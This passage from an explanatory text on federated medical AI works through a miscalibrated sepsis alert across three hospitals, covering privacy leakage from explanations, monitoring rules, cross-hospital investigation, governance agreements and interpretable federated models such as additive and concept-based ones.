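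Comparing a background average before and after one patient is added can reveal that patient's data, although a single average over many people is usually harmless. Suppose Hospital A uses 99 background patients with an average lactate of 1.20, then adds one more. If the lactate attribution for the patient being explained falls from 0.90 to 0.87, the average must have risen to 1.26. The total has gone from 118.8 to 126, so the added patient's lactate was 7.2. If Hospital A had used all 6,000 of its patients as the background, adding the same person would have changed the attribution by only about 0.0005, which rounding to two decimal places would usually have hidden. Hospitals still have a reason to use small backgrounds, because they make attributions faster to compute.

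An explanation also exposes the patient it describes. Anyone who knows the model's weight for lactate and the background average can convert an attribution of 0.9 back into the patient's exact lactate level. A federation that collected explanations on a central server, perhaps to monitor drift, could therefore be collecting patient records in another form. It is safer to combine many patients' explanations before they leave the hospital, as xFedAlign does.

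It is unclear how much safer this is. Wasif and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which images had been used in training, but only with handwritten digits. When the data was divided unequally, the attacker's advantage (the rate of correct identifications minus the rate of false ones) was 0.004 with xFedAlign and 0.015 with separate explanations. When the data was divided equally, it was 0.004 with xFedAlign and 0.001 with separate explanations. All the values are close to zero, so the attack barely worked against any of the methods. A stronger attack, or hospital records with rare combinations of findings, would be a more demanding test.

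## Investigating an alert when the evidence lies in several hospitals

The clinician at Hospital C has to decide about her patient within hours. She can examine the patient again, repeat the lactate test and look for an infection without knowing where the model's lactate weight came from. An investigation across three hospitals takes far longer and mostly benefits later patients. It is worth starting when clinicians keep getting alerts they can't explain, or when the staff who monitor the model see signs that it has become unreliable.

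### Clinical alerts and monitoring alarms

One doubtful clinical alert about a patient is weak evidence against the model. Even if the model's risk estimates were perfect, 40 of every 100 patients with an estimated sepsis risk of 60% would turn out not to have sepsis. A monitoring alarm warns of a problem with the model, but it doesn't identify the patients whose estimates were wrong.

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) propose rules for raising such alarms and for releasing new versions of a medical model. They posted a preprint in March 2026, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the study on 13 October, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. Under these rules, an alarm goes off if the model's performance on new patients falls below a fixed floor, if it falls clearly below its performance on a reserved test set, or if the new patients' data differ greatly from earlier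 data. The third check uses a drift score, the share of measurements whose distribution has changed significantly. Rotalinti and colleagues (2026) mention more accurate measuring technology and changes in the population as reasons for such shifts.

In the preprint, the researchers took a sepsis model through 11 versions, using records of 20,336 patients from one hospital. The drift score stayed at zero while all new patients came from that hospital, but rose to 0.41 when half came from a second hospital. In a federation, a score that compares hospitals would therefore also pick up ordinary differences between them. The alarm, which required a score above 0.90 or poor performance, went off twice, both times after the researchers had heavily distorted the data. This shows that the rules can work as intended, but it doesn't show how soon they would catch a real fault.

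The fault behind the alert at Hospital C might never set off the alarm. If the lactate weight was wrong from the start, there is no drift to detect. The performance checks in the sepsis demonstration used sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model finds. A model that overestimates risk sends too many alerts, which raises its sensitivity. Afdideh and colleagues also tracked calibration, which is how well the estimated risks match what happens to patients, but they didn't use it to trigger alarms. A clinician's complaint could therefore be the first sign of the fault.

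### Reproducing the alert

The investigators first have to reproduce the 60% risk, using the patient's measurements from the time of the alert and the version of the model then in use. If her respiratory rate has since fallen to 20, her current values give a score of 0.0 and a risk of 50%, which is too low for an alert. Investigators who entered those values might wrongly conclude that the software had malfunctioned. Using a newer version of the model could mislead them in the same way.

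*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) recommends version control and provenance tracking (records of where data and models came from) so that developers can identify changes in how a system behaves. In AEGIS, the log also includes the thresholds in use, a digital fingerprint of each dataset and the reason for each decision. These records are enough to reconstruct why a hospital released a version of the model. To reconstruct one patient's alert, Hospital C must also save her inputs, the time and the version number.

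### What Hospital C can find out alone

Hospital C can check whether the lactate result belongs to this patient and is in the right units. If both are true, it can then test the model's calibration on local patients. In the earlier example, 38 of 100 patients with an estimated risk of about 60% had sepsis. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 29% and 48%, still well below 60%. With only ten patients, four cases of sepsis would have been weak evidence that the estimate was wrong, because four or fewer cases would occur about one time in six even if the true risk were 60%.

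The hospital can then look for the input responsible for the error. The model gives the same 60% risk to a patient with a lactate of 2.0 and a respiratory rate of 38 as to one with a lactate of 4.0 and a respiratory rate of 18. If Hospital C's own lactate weight of 0.2 is right for its patients, the true risks are 45% and 31%. The error grows with lactate, which suggests that the shared lactate weight is too high. A hundred patients are too few to show this reliably, but Hospital C has 1,000 patients in its training data.

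If the hospital's technical staff saved their last local update, they can subtract their own contribution from the shared weight and calculate that the other two hospitals averaged (0.50 − 0.02) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.53.

Hospital C now knows that data from other hospitals made the model rely on lactate more than Hospital C's own patients justify, but it doesn't know why. The other hospitals may treat different patients, define sepsis differently, have mixed up their units, or order the test for different reasons. Any of these could produce a weight of 0.53, and nobody at Hospital C can open the records needed to tell them apart.

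Regular testing would have revealed the overestimate before anyone complained. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes that hospitals repeat local validation and fine-tuning for as long as they use a model, instead of relying on a test before deployment. It acknowledges that this may take more resources.

### What the server's logs can add

The coordinating server's logs should show which hospitals took part in each round, how many patients they trained on and which model resulted. If the server also saved each hospital's update, the investigators will see lactate weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and know to start with Hospital A. If the federation used secure aggregation, they will find only the total of 5,000.

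*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) discusses another way of hiding updates, homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In benchmarks by NVIDIA, which makes the federated learning software the paper describes, this encryption made training take 20% longer and messages 15 times larger. The framework would require homomorphic encryption, differential privacy or both whenever the data and the model are both high-risk. A neural network that warns of sepsis would probably meet both conditions, because it uses sensitive records and directly affects care. Logs may therefore be least informative in the federations where mistakes do the most harm.

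Hospitals can partly avoid this problem by keeping their own updates and disclosing them if an investigation needs them. Investigators can then compare the disclosed values with the logged total. If Hospital A gave its value as 3,000 instead of 3,600, the three values would add up to 4,400 instead of the logged 5,000, and the investigators would know that someone had made a mistake, but not who. Two mistakes could also cancel out and go unnoticed.

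Even a complete log would show only that Hospital A's weight was high, not why.

### Asking Hospitals A and B

Suppose the cause is how Hospital A orders lactate tests. Its doctors order them mainly when they already suspect sepsis. The model requires a lactate value for every patient, so Hospital A's software filled in 1.1, a normal level, for untested patients. Hospital B tests all its patients, and Hospital C excluded untested patients from its training data.

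The investigators send the same federated queries to all three hospitals, which run them on their own computers. As before, the figures are invented.

| Query | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the training data | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Average lactate in the training data | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Patients with a laboratory result for lactate | **400** | 3,000 | 1,000 |
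| Average lactate among tested patients | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Sepsis among tested patients | 60% | 26% | 25% |
| Sepsis among untested patients | 24% | – | – |
| Lactate weight, fitted to tested patients only | **0.2** | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The number of laboratory results reveals the problem, but the average of 1.2 doesn't, because a hospital that tested everyone with a fever might have the same average. The count has to come from the laboratory's database, since the training data contain a lactate value for all 6,000 patients. A query for the full distribution of values in the training data would also have revealed the problem, by showing 5,600 patients with exactly 1.1.

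Tested patients at Hospitals A and C have the same average lactate, but 60% of those at A had sepsis, compared with 25% at C. The doctors at A evidently had other reasons to suspect sepsis, such as confusion or a visibly infected wound, which the model doesn't use. In A's training data, any lactate other than 1.1 meant that a doctor was already worried. Training couldn't separate the effect of lactate from what the doctor's worry indicated, so the lactate weight includes both.

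When Hospital A fits the lactate weight to its 400 tested patients alone, the weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The estimate is uncertain by about 0.13 in either direction, so even the upper end of the range, about 0.33, is well below 0.6. The new weight may still differ from the true effect of lactate, because it describes only patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. To confirm the explanation, staff at Hospital A could read a sample of charts and note why doctors ordered each test.

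Hospital A had little reason to notice any of this. As long as its doctors keep ordering tests the same way, a high lactate there is associated with sepsis, and the model's estimates may be accurate. But those estimates partly reflect the doctors' own suspicions. At Hospital C, a lactate result doesn't imply the same suspicion, so the model overestimates the risk.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, a tool that searches training data for misleading patterns of this kind. As ICT&health reports in *Nieuwe tool spoort verborgen bias in medische AI op*, they tested it on skin cancer images from two clinics. One clinic mainly treated high-risk patients, and the two used different cameras, so a model could have learned to predict cancer from camera quality. One clinic also often placed a ruler in the picture. A clinic that searched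 only its own images might discover the ruler if it appeared more often next to cancers, but it couldn't discover the camera problem if all its images came from the same camera. Likewise, a hospital that runs such a tool only on its own records will miss patterns that appear only in a comparison between hospitals.

### Limits of federated queries

Investigators can learn from queries only what they think to ask about. If none of them had suspected testing habits, they might have compared age, sex and average lactate and found nothing unusual.

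Privacy rules can also block an answer. Suppose the three hospitals withhold any count below ten. The investigators want to know how patients with almost the same measurements as the patient at Hospital C fared, but A has only eight such patients, B six and C four. Secure aggregation could give the investigators the total of 18 without revealing the separate counts, but the total would not help them find a difference between the hospitals. They could include patients with a wider range of lactate levels to bring each count up to ten, but those patients would resemble her less.

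Even large counts can reveal information about a single patient when combined. If Hospital A reports that 400 patients were tested, and then that 399 of them live outside a certain village, anyone who knows the hospital's only patient from that village learns that she was tested. Hospitals therefore have to check each query against earlier ones or limit how many they answer.

Hospitals also have to define the terms in a query in the same way. Suppose Hospital A records sepsis in anyone with an infection, a fever and a fast pulse, while Hospital C also requires signs of organ damage. Part of the difference between 60% and 25% would then come from the definitions. The calibration test would be affected too, because if 55 of Hospital C's 100 patients met Hospital A's definition, the model's estimate of 60% would look reasonable. It would be worse if a hospital used high lactate as one of its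 criteria for sepsis, since the model would then learn the hospital's definition rather than anything about the disease. The investigators could ask each hospital to apply one definition to its original records, though this takes more work than counting diagnosis codes.

### Comparing versions of the model

The investigators can also retrain the model without Hospital A. Leaving A out of only the last average lowers the patient's predicted risk to 49%, as shown earlier, but that isn't a proper test of a model trained without A. All three hospitals could then compare the retrained model with the current one on recent patients.

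This comparison would show how much Hospital A's data matter but not what is wrong with them. A mix-up of units at A could lead to the same result. It is more informative to change only the suspected fault. If Hospital A kept its 400 tested patients and left out the other 5,600, the shared lactate weight would be

$$\frac{400 \times 0.2 + 3{,}000 \times 0.4 + 1{,}000 \times 0.2}{4{,}400} \approx 0.34$$

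With the rest of the model unchanged, the patient's risk would be about 48%, so there would be no alert. Leaving out Hospital A gives almost the same result, but here A's data is corrected rather than all discarded. In practice, the hospitals might do better to keep all 6,000 patients and add an input that records whether anyone measured lactate. They would still have to decide whether the model should use a doctor's suspicion as evidence.

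The 48% estimate is also still higher than the 38% that Hospital C found among its own patients, because Hospital B's larger weight raises it. Correcting one hospital's data can therefore leave a shared model inaccurate for another hospital.

By now the investigators have used evidence from four places:

| Step | Who holds the evidence | What it shows here |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the alert | Hospital C | The model really did give 60% |
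| Check local calibration | Hospital C | The true rate is about 38%, and the lactate weight is probably too high |
| Read the training logs | Server, or each hospital if updates are hidden | Hospital A's weight is the highest |
| Run federated queries | Hospitals A and B | Hospital A tested only 400 patients |
| Compare versions | All three hospitals | Correcting A's data would prevent the alert |

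The clinician at Hospital C could have arranged the first two steps. The decisive count was in Hospital A's laboratory database.

### Recalibrate, suspend or retrain

Hospital C can act before the federation agrees on anything. The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount from every score. Subtracting 0.9 brings the risk for patients like this one from 60% down to 38%. Here is what it does for two others, again assuming that Hospital C's own lactate weight is right for its patients:

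| Patient at Hospital C | Shared model | After subtracting 0.9 | With C's own lactate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate 3.0, respiratory rate 28 | 60% | 38% | 38% |
| Lactate 8.0, respiratory rate 20 | 92% | 83% | 52% |
| Lactate 1.0, respiratory rate 38 | 48% | 27% | 40% |

The correction is right for the first patient, too small for the second and too large for the third. It works when a model's estimates are all off by a similar amount, but the fault here is in one weight. Hospital C could use its own lactate weight instead, but its model would then differ from the other hospitals' model.

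Recalibration is sometimes enough. In the AEGIS preprint, sensitivity fell from 0.72 in the first version of the model to 0.43 in the last of the 11, after the researchers had corrupted a large batch of data, and the rules rejected that last version. But its AUC had barely changed, from 0.922 to 0.912. The model could still rank sick patients above healthy ones, so lowering the alert threshold might have restored much of the lost sensitivity.

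Whether to suspend the model in the meantime depends on the harm of suspending it and the harm of keeping it running. Of 100 alerts at the 60% level, 62 send a clinician to a patient without sepsis, while 38 are correct, and some of those might come before anyone has noticed the illness. BMJ Future Health (2026) lists the speed and severity of drift as features to consider when choosing a response. Hospital C might reasonably correct the scores and keep the alerts if overestimates are the only fault. The case for suspending the model would be much stronger if it were missing cases, because clinicians may look less closely at patients without an alert.

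Retraining needs all three hospitals, and they may not agree on the result. Hospital A could lose accuracy when the model stops picking up its doctors' suspicions. AEGIS can approve a new version, approve it conditionally, send it for clinical review or reject it, but it tests every version on a single reserved set of patients. When the researchers applied its rules to a model that outlines brain tumours, they first trained the model on scans of treated patients and then added scans taken before surgery. Over four versions, the model's Dice score on the newly arriving scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931, while its score on the reserved set of treated patients fell from 0.742 to 0.707. AEGIS rejected all four versions. A federation that reserved its test patients at Hospital A could similarly reject an improvement for Hospital C. It therefore needs a test set at each hospital and a rule for conflicting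 results.

The rules need checking too. In the sepsis demonstration, one version went to clinical review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below the reference, more than the limit of 0.015. The next version was 0.026 below the reference but was approved. The preprint doesn't explain why the decisions differed.

### What privacy law forbids and what contracts leave out

Hospital A might refuse a query by citing privacy law when the actual obstacle is that nobody has agreed to answer it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi et al., 2026) argues that HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both let hospitals analyse patient data for health care operations or security under certain conditions. According to the paper, most institutions still avoid large searches of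 identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. It treats these difficulties as operational rather than as insurmountable legal barriers. However, the paper is discussing searches for suspicious patterns in patient visits, so its view doesn't settle what one hospital may ask another.

If Hospital C asked for the charts of Hospital A's 400 tested patients, A would need a legal basis for disclosing identifiable records, and might not have one. If C asked only how many patients had a lactate test, privacy law would be much less likely to prevent an answer, because a single large number identifies nobody. But A's staff would still have to search identifiable records to produce the number, and an agreement that allows them to use the data only for training might not cover an investigation.

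| Obstacle | Mainly due to | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital C can't read A's charts | Privacy law | A's staff read them and report the findings |
| The server has only the sum of the updates | Security design | Each hospital keeps its own updates |
| Hospitals withhold small counts | Privacy policy | Wider categories or combined totals |
| Hospitals define sepsis differently | Lack of a common standard | One definition for investigations |
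| Hospital A doesn't have to answer | Contract | A duty to reply by a deadline |
| Nobody has time to run the queries | Contract and budget | Funded staff time at each hospital |
| No one is in charge | Contract | A named lead investigator |

The last three obstacles would remain even without privacy laws. Hospital A would have to pay an analyst to investigate a problem that mainly affects another hospital's patients, and it might be blamed for the problem. It is also unclear who should lead the investigation, because Hospital C has the complaint, Hospital A has the evidence, and whoever runs the server has the logs. A company that sells the model may be legally responsible for it but have no access to any of the records.

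### If someone corrupted the data deliberately

Tampering could also have distorted Hospital A's lactate values. The investigators might not know this at first, because deliberate corruption can look like ordinary bias or drift. They would follow the same steps, but they would also have to protect the logs and could no longer simply trust each hospital's answers.

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and built eight hypothetical scenarios from them. In one, 20 to 50 institutions train a shared model to examine tissue samples, and one compromised institution causes the model to misclassify rare cancers at all of them. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would take more than a year, compared with six to twelve months for a similar problem in a single hospital's X-ray model. One reason is that privacy protections limit who can inspect the data and the individual updates.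 Tracing the source would also require detailed forensic analysis of the model's parameters, which they say current healthcare federations don't perform.

These delays are expert estimates, not measurements. Abtahi and colleagues state that none of the scenarios describes a real incident, and they rate their confidence in this scenario as medium.

The delay would depend heavily on how common the disease is and whether hospitals combine their results. Suppose each of 50 hospitals sees five cases of a rare cancer a year, and the model begins to miss two of the five instead of one. No single hospital would notice the extra miss, but together they would see missed cases rise from 50 to 100 out of 250, which would be hard to overlook. A regular federated query that adds up missed diagnoses could detect the problem much sooner, even if it couldn't identify the source.

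Abtahi and colleagues suggest that staff at each institution look for the source by watching for local models that disagree unusually often with the others. They describe this method as theoretical and unvalidated. Like other forms of outlier detection, it could also flag Hospital C's genuine weight of 0.2.

### What hospitals need to agree on beforehand

Bottomly and colleagues identify the lack of shared accountability and decision-making between institutions as one of the main gaps in governing federated learning. Their framework draws on experience with a federated network of the US National Cancer Institute and includes an AI governance committee with representatives from the participating sites. The committee approves the arrangement, oversees all modelling work, and collects documents such as a description of the model's intended use, a record of who holds which role, and the privacy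 settings for updates. Each site also has its own security and privacy officers.

These documents would give an investigator a good start, but the framework mainly covers approving a project before and after training. It leaves the monitoring of a model in use to normal machine-learning practice, which usually assumes that one organisation has the data. Bottomly and colleagues also present their tables as illustrative guides, not validated instruments.

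They describe a disagreement that would directly affect federated queries. The team leading the project may want to run its own code at every site, while the other sites may see outside code as a threat to their systems. If a site doesn't allow it, the team depends on local administrators to make each change, and an investigator who needed a new query would have to wait for them too. Hospitals could approve a set of standard queries in advance, including one that counts the patients with a real result for each input, and review any others separately.

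Based on their experience with the Nordic-Baltic network, Peltonen and Chomutare recommend planning before implementation and offering tiers of participation. In the sepsis federation, the tiers could depend on staffing. A hospital with its own data team might promise to answer queries within days, while a small hospital might take part in training but rely on a partner to run its queries. The agreement would have to state what each hospital can do, because a hospital's data influences the model at every site even if nobody can investigate that data.

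The AEGIS rules add that people should fix thresholds before they see the results. If Hospital C argued after the fact that 38 cases out of 100 were too few, Hospital A could reply that chance or C's definition of sepsis explained the difference. Setting the threshold in advance avoids much of that argument.

For the sepsis federation, an agreement about investigations could cover the following points:

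- **Starting an investigation:** the calibration error, number of complaints or monitoring alarm that triggers one.
- **The lead:** a named person who can send queries to every hospital, and a substitute if the lead's own hospital is under investigation.
- **Records:** the inputs and model version for each alert, the server's logs and each hospital's own updates, with a period for which everyone must keep them.
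- **Queries:** the standard questions, the smallest count that hospitals will release, and the definition of sepsis that they will use.
- **Time and money:** a deadline for answers and a budget for the staff who produce them.
- **Decisions:** who may recalibrate or suspend the model at one hospital, who may withdraw it everywhere, and what happens when a new version helps some hospitals and harms others.

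The hospitals could test the agreement before anyone depends on it. One of them would introduce an error into a practice copy of its data, such as recording a normal lactate value for every untested patient, and the lead investigator would have to find it using only the logs and queries the agreement allows.

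## Federated models built to be readable

Hospital C's staff could suspect lactate early in their investigation because the sepsis model has a visible weight for it. With a deep network, they would have needed an explanation method such as SHAP. Interpretable-by-design models don't need such methods because people can read them directly. Hospitals can train these models together, but averaging the hospitals' updates can produce a readable structure that is wrong for all of them.

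### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that when a decision can seriously harm someone, people should build a readable model from the start instead of adding explanations to an opaque one.

Her main reason is that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it reproduced everything the model computes, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when.

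An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simple model could have used race as a substitute for them. Rudin makes a similar complaint about heatmaps, which show where in an image a network found evidence but not how the network used it. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

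A readable model also makes it easier for a clinician to account for facts the model lacks. Suppose the clinician at Hospital C learns that her patient has just had a seizure, which could explain the lactate of 3.0. She can replace that value with a typical 1.2 and recalculate the score as −2.5 + 0.6 + 1.4 = −0.5, a risk of about 38% instead of 60%. With an opaque model, she would have to guess how much to adjust the risk.

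Short models also leave less room for typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If people enter 1% of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. With eight inputs, about 8% will.

### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models must be less accurate than complex ones, particularly for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful measurements such as laboratory results. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, which helped them notice and correct problems in the data.

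These examples don't settle whether simple models can match complex ones in medicine. Rearrest may be hard to predict by any method, which would explain why a simple rule matches a complex one. Images are also a different kind of data, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains with images, though she thinks researchers can build in some kinds of readability without losing accuracy.

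Even people who favour readable models accept part of the objection. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, endorse her position for medicine but warn that simple scores may be inaccurate on complex data. *Federated Rule Ensemble Method in Medical Data* (2026) notes that simpler structures may limit performance.

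The disagreement is partly about who has the burden of proof. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so they can't know how much accuracy they would have lost. If the readable model is just as accurate, there is little reason to use the opaque one. If the readable model finds 87 of 100 cancers and the opaque model finds 90, the readable one is worth using only if clinicians who can follow it prevent enough other mistakes to make up for the three additional missed cancers.

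### Additive models: one curve for each input

An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

$$g(\mu) = \beta + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected outcome, which in the sepsis example is the probability of sepsis, and $g$ converts it to a convenient scale such as log-odds. The starting value is $\beta$, and each input $j$ has a curve $f_j$ that anyone can draw and inspect. The sepsis formula is an additive model in which both curves are straight lines.

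With hundreds of inputs, even straight lines become hard to follow, so developers often make the model sparse, meaning that it uses only a few of them. They can do this by adding a penalty to the training error:

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{k}\sum_{i \in k} L_i(w) \;+\; \rho \sum_j |w_j|$$

$L_i$ is the error for patient $i$ at hospital $k$, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. An input gets a weight of zero unless a nonzero weight would reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty. *Predictive Modeling of Hospital Readmission* (2021) describes an early federated model of this kind, which predicted whether a patient would be hospitalized for heart disease within one or two years and identified the most important inputs.

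The hospitals have to choose the inputs together. If each of three hospitals picked its own five from a list of 20, the average of their models could contain 15. *Federated Rule Ensemble Method in Medical Data* therefore solves the penalised problem jointly, so that every hospital selects the same inputs. The model's inputs include if-then rules, such as "lactate above 2 and respiratory rate above 22", each with its own weight.

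Hospitals can also exchange finished scores. In *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score*, three Korean hospitals each developed a score for the risk that an emergency patient would die within two days. The scores had an AUC of 0.913 to 0.930 at the hospitals that developed them and at least 0.885 at the others. This shows that a short score can work fairly well at a hospital that contributed no data to it, although exchanging scores isn't federated training.

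*FedNAMs* (Nanda, Balija and Sahoo, 2025) replaces the straight lines with flexible curves. It gives each input its own small neural network with three hidden layers of 20 units. No other input enters that network, so one graph can show the network's entire behaviour. The participants share the networks' weights but not their own records.

The paper gives two formulas for combining the participants' models. One averages the models' weights, counting each participant in proportion to its number of records, as in federated averaging. The other averages the models' curves and counts every participant equally. The results can differ because averaging two networks' weights can produce a curve that resembles neither network's curve, while averaging their curves always produces the one halfway between them.

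Nanda and colleagues simulated three participants with public datasets, including 1,025 heart disease records. They claim that their model was only slightly less accurate than an ordinary federated network, but their tables list the inputs' contributions, not accuracies. The table for the wine dataset also contains heart disease inputs such as age and cholesterol, apparently by mistake. The study therefore gives little evidence about how much accuracy the model loses. The researchers also did not test the curves with clinicians.

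### When hospitals' curves point in opposite directions

In the heart disease data, predicted risk rose with age for some participants and fell or fluctuated for others. Chest pain type also had opposite effects across participants. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this happened because the participants' data differed. It could also be due to chance, because dividing 1,025 records by three leaves each participant with fewer than 350.

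Real hospitals could have opposite patterns for medical reasons. Suppose the three hospitals add an age curve to the sepsis model. At Hospital A, older patients have a higher risk. Hospital B has a large cancer unit where younger patients receive stronger chemotherapy, which weakens their defences against infection, so its older patients have a lower risk. At Hospital C, age makes no difference. For an 80-year-old, the curves combine as follows:

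| Hospital | Share of all patients | Contribution of age | Share × contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared model | 1.0 | | **0** |

If the same happens at other ages, the shared curve is flat. A clinician would conclude that age doesn't affect the risk, which is true only at Hospital C. For an 80-year-old whose other measurements give a score of 0.4, the shared model estimates a risk of 60%. The estimate would be 71% with Hospital A's age curve and 35% with Hospital B's. If each hospital counted equally, age would contribute −0.17, making old age look slightly protective.

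The hospitals can detect this without revealing their curves if each one also reports the square of its contribution, and secure aggregation adds up the squares in the same way as the contributions. The weighted average of the squares is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.45. Because the average contribution is zero, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.45, or about 0.67. If age had made no difference at any hospital, the standard deviation would have been zero. A shared curve should therefore include a band that shows how much the hospitals differ.

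The band wouldn't explain the difference. If someone at Hospital B suggested chemotherapy as the explanation, the hospitals could add a rule such as "under 50 and receiving chemotherapy". Separate curves for age and treatment can't represent that combination. All three hospitals would need to have recorded the treatment.

### Concept models: findings first, then the diagnosis

Curves for individual pixels would be useless, so readable models for images often work with larger units. A concept model first predicts findings that clinicians have names for, such as an enlarged heart, and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings. In its simplest form, a concept bottleneck model, it computes

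$$z = g(x), \qquad \hat c_j = h_j(z), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c_1, \dots, \hat c_m)$$

where $x$ is the image and $z$ is a list of numbers that a network $g$ extracts from it. The module $h_j$ predicts finding $j$, and $f$ combines the findings into a diagnosis. The step from image to findings remains opaque, but a clinician who disagrees with a finding can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes.

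Training such a model requires images with labelled findings, and hospitals usually label different findings. In *Federated Concept-Based Models*, Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues (2026) address this by training each finding's module separately.

1. The server sends every hospital the image network, a module for each finding and a module for the diagnosis.
2. Each hospital trains the image network and the modules for which it has labels, and leaves the other modules unchanged.
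3. The server averages each module over only the hospitals that trained it.
4. If a new hospital joins with labels for a new finding, the server adds a module and adjusts the parts that use it.

For a finding $j$, the new weights are

$$\phi_j = \sum_{k \in K_j} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{r \in K_j} n_r}\,\phi_j^{(k)}$$

where $K_j$ is the group of hospitals that trained the module and $n_k$ is the number of patients at hospital $k$. If only Hospitals A and B label consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air, A's module counts for two thirds and B's for one third. Hospital C receives the module as well, although it has no labels of its own with which to test it.

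The images and labels stay at each hospital. In some versions, hospitals also send a map of how the findings appear to depend on each other, and the server keeps the best-supported links.

Fenoglio and colleagues tested the method with up to 20 simulated hospitals, ten of which took part in each round. They used five artificial datasets and two public collections of chest X-rays. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the X-rays.

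| Model | Pneumothorax, pooled data | Pneumothorax, federated | Any abnormality, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 74.1 | 64.8 | 72.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 73.9 | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| Concept embeddings | 73.1 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Concept graph | 68.8 | 63.6 | 71.6 |
| Causal concept graph | 72.8 | 65.6 | 69.4 |

Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. A model with concept embeddings represents each finding as a list of numbers instead of a single probability. The two graph models use links between findings.

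With pooled data, the four readable models were between 0.2 and 5.4 percentage points less accurate than the opaque network. With federated training, three of the four were more accurate than the opaque network. Every model was at least five points less accurate with federated training than with pooled data, a larger difference than the pooled-data gap between most of the readable models and the opaque network.

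This is some evidence against the claim that imaging models must perform much worse if they are readable. However, all the models used the same fairly small image network, so the experiment doesn't compare them with the best available systems for chest X-rays. The findings in the pneumothorax data came from an AI model that matches images with text, not from radiologists. In the other collection, the task was to say whether an X-ray had any abnormal finding, which is unusually easy to derive from a list of findings.

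Privacy noise may reduce the accuracy of readable models more than that of opaque ones. When Fenoglio and colleagues made the privacy setting stricter by lowering ε from 10 to 1 on an artificial dataset about lung disease, the concept bottleneck's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 72.7%, while the opaque network's fell from 80.0% to 77.3%. The bottleneck's results varied widely between runs at the stricter setting, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

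The researchers also simulated a clinician's corrections by replacing predicted findings with the labels in the dataset. This improved the remaining predictions about as much in the federated model as in one trained on pooled data. No clinicians took part, and in practice they sometimes make wrong corrections or miss findings that need correcting.

### When two hospitals use "consolidation" differently

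Suppose radiologists at Hospital A record consolidation only when a dense shadow hides the blood vessels, while those at Hospital B also record it for faint, hazy shadows. A patient at Hospital C has a hazy shadow. A's module would give her a score of −1.4 for consolidation, a probability of about 20%, and B's would give her 1.4, or about 80%. If the modules only add up weighted features, the shared module gives two thirds of −1.4 plus one third of 1.4, which is about −0.47, or a probability of about 39%.

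The clinician at C would probably read 39% as doubt about the image, but A's and B's radiologists might agree completely about what the image shows and differ only in how they define the finding. If she corrects the finding to "present", she is using her own hospital's definition, while the diagnosis module learned from a mixture of A's and B's.

Fenoglio and colleagues tested this problem by reversing labels at some of the simulated hospitals. Accuracy hardly changed when they reversed labels for 30% of the findings at 30% of the hospitals. When they targeted 60% of the findings at 60% of the hospitals, accuracy fell as they reversed more labels, especially on the lung disease data. They averaged accuracy over all the findings and the diagnosis, so they could have missed poor accuracy on a single finding.

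A related experiment is more worrying because the diagnoses stayed accurate while the findings became wrong. The researchers gave each finding's label in the lung disease data a 60% chance of being changed to a wrong one. The embedding model still got 81.3% of the diagnoses right, the same as with clean labels, but its accuracy on the findings fell from 91.0% to 16.1%. A likely reason is that most labels were now reversed, so the modules learned the findings in reverse and the diagnosis module learned to interpret them that way. A hospital that checked only the diagnoses would have missed the problem, and its clinicians would have read wrong explanations for them.

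Few real datasets have so many wrong labels, and the findings were still 88.6% accurate when labels had a 30% chance of being wrong. But the result shows that hospitals have to test the findings separately from the diagnosis. Radiologists at each hospital could label the same few hundred public X-rays to check whether they mean the same thing by "consolidation". Fenoglio and colleagues suggest looking for disagreement in the updates to each module, but leave this to future work.

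### Prototype models: comparing an image with learned examples

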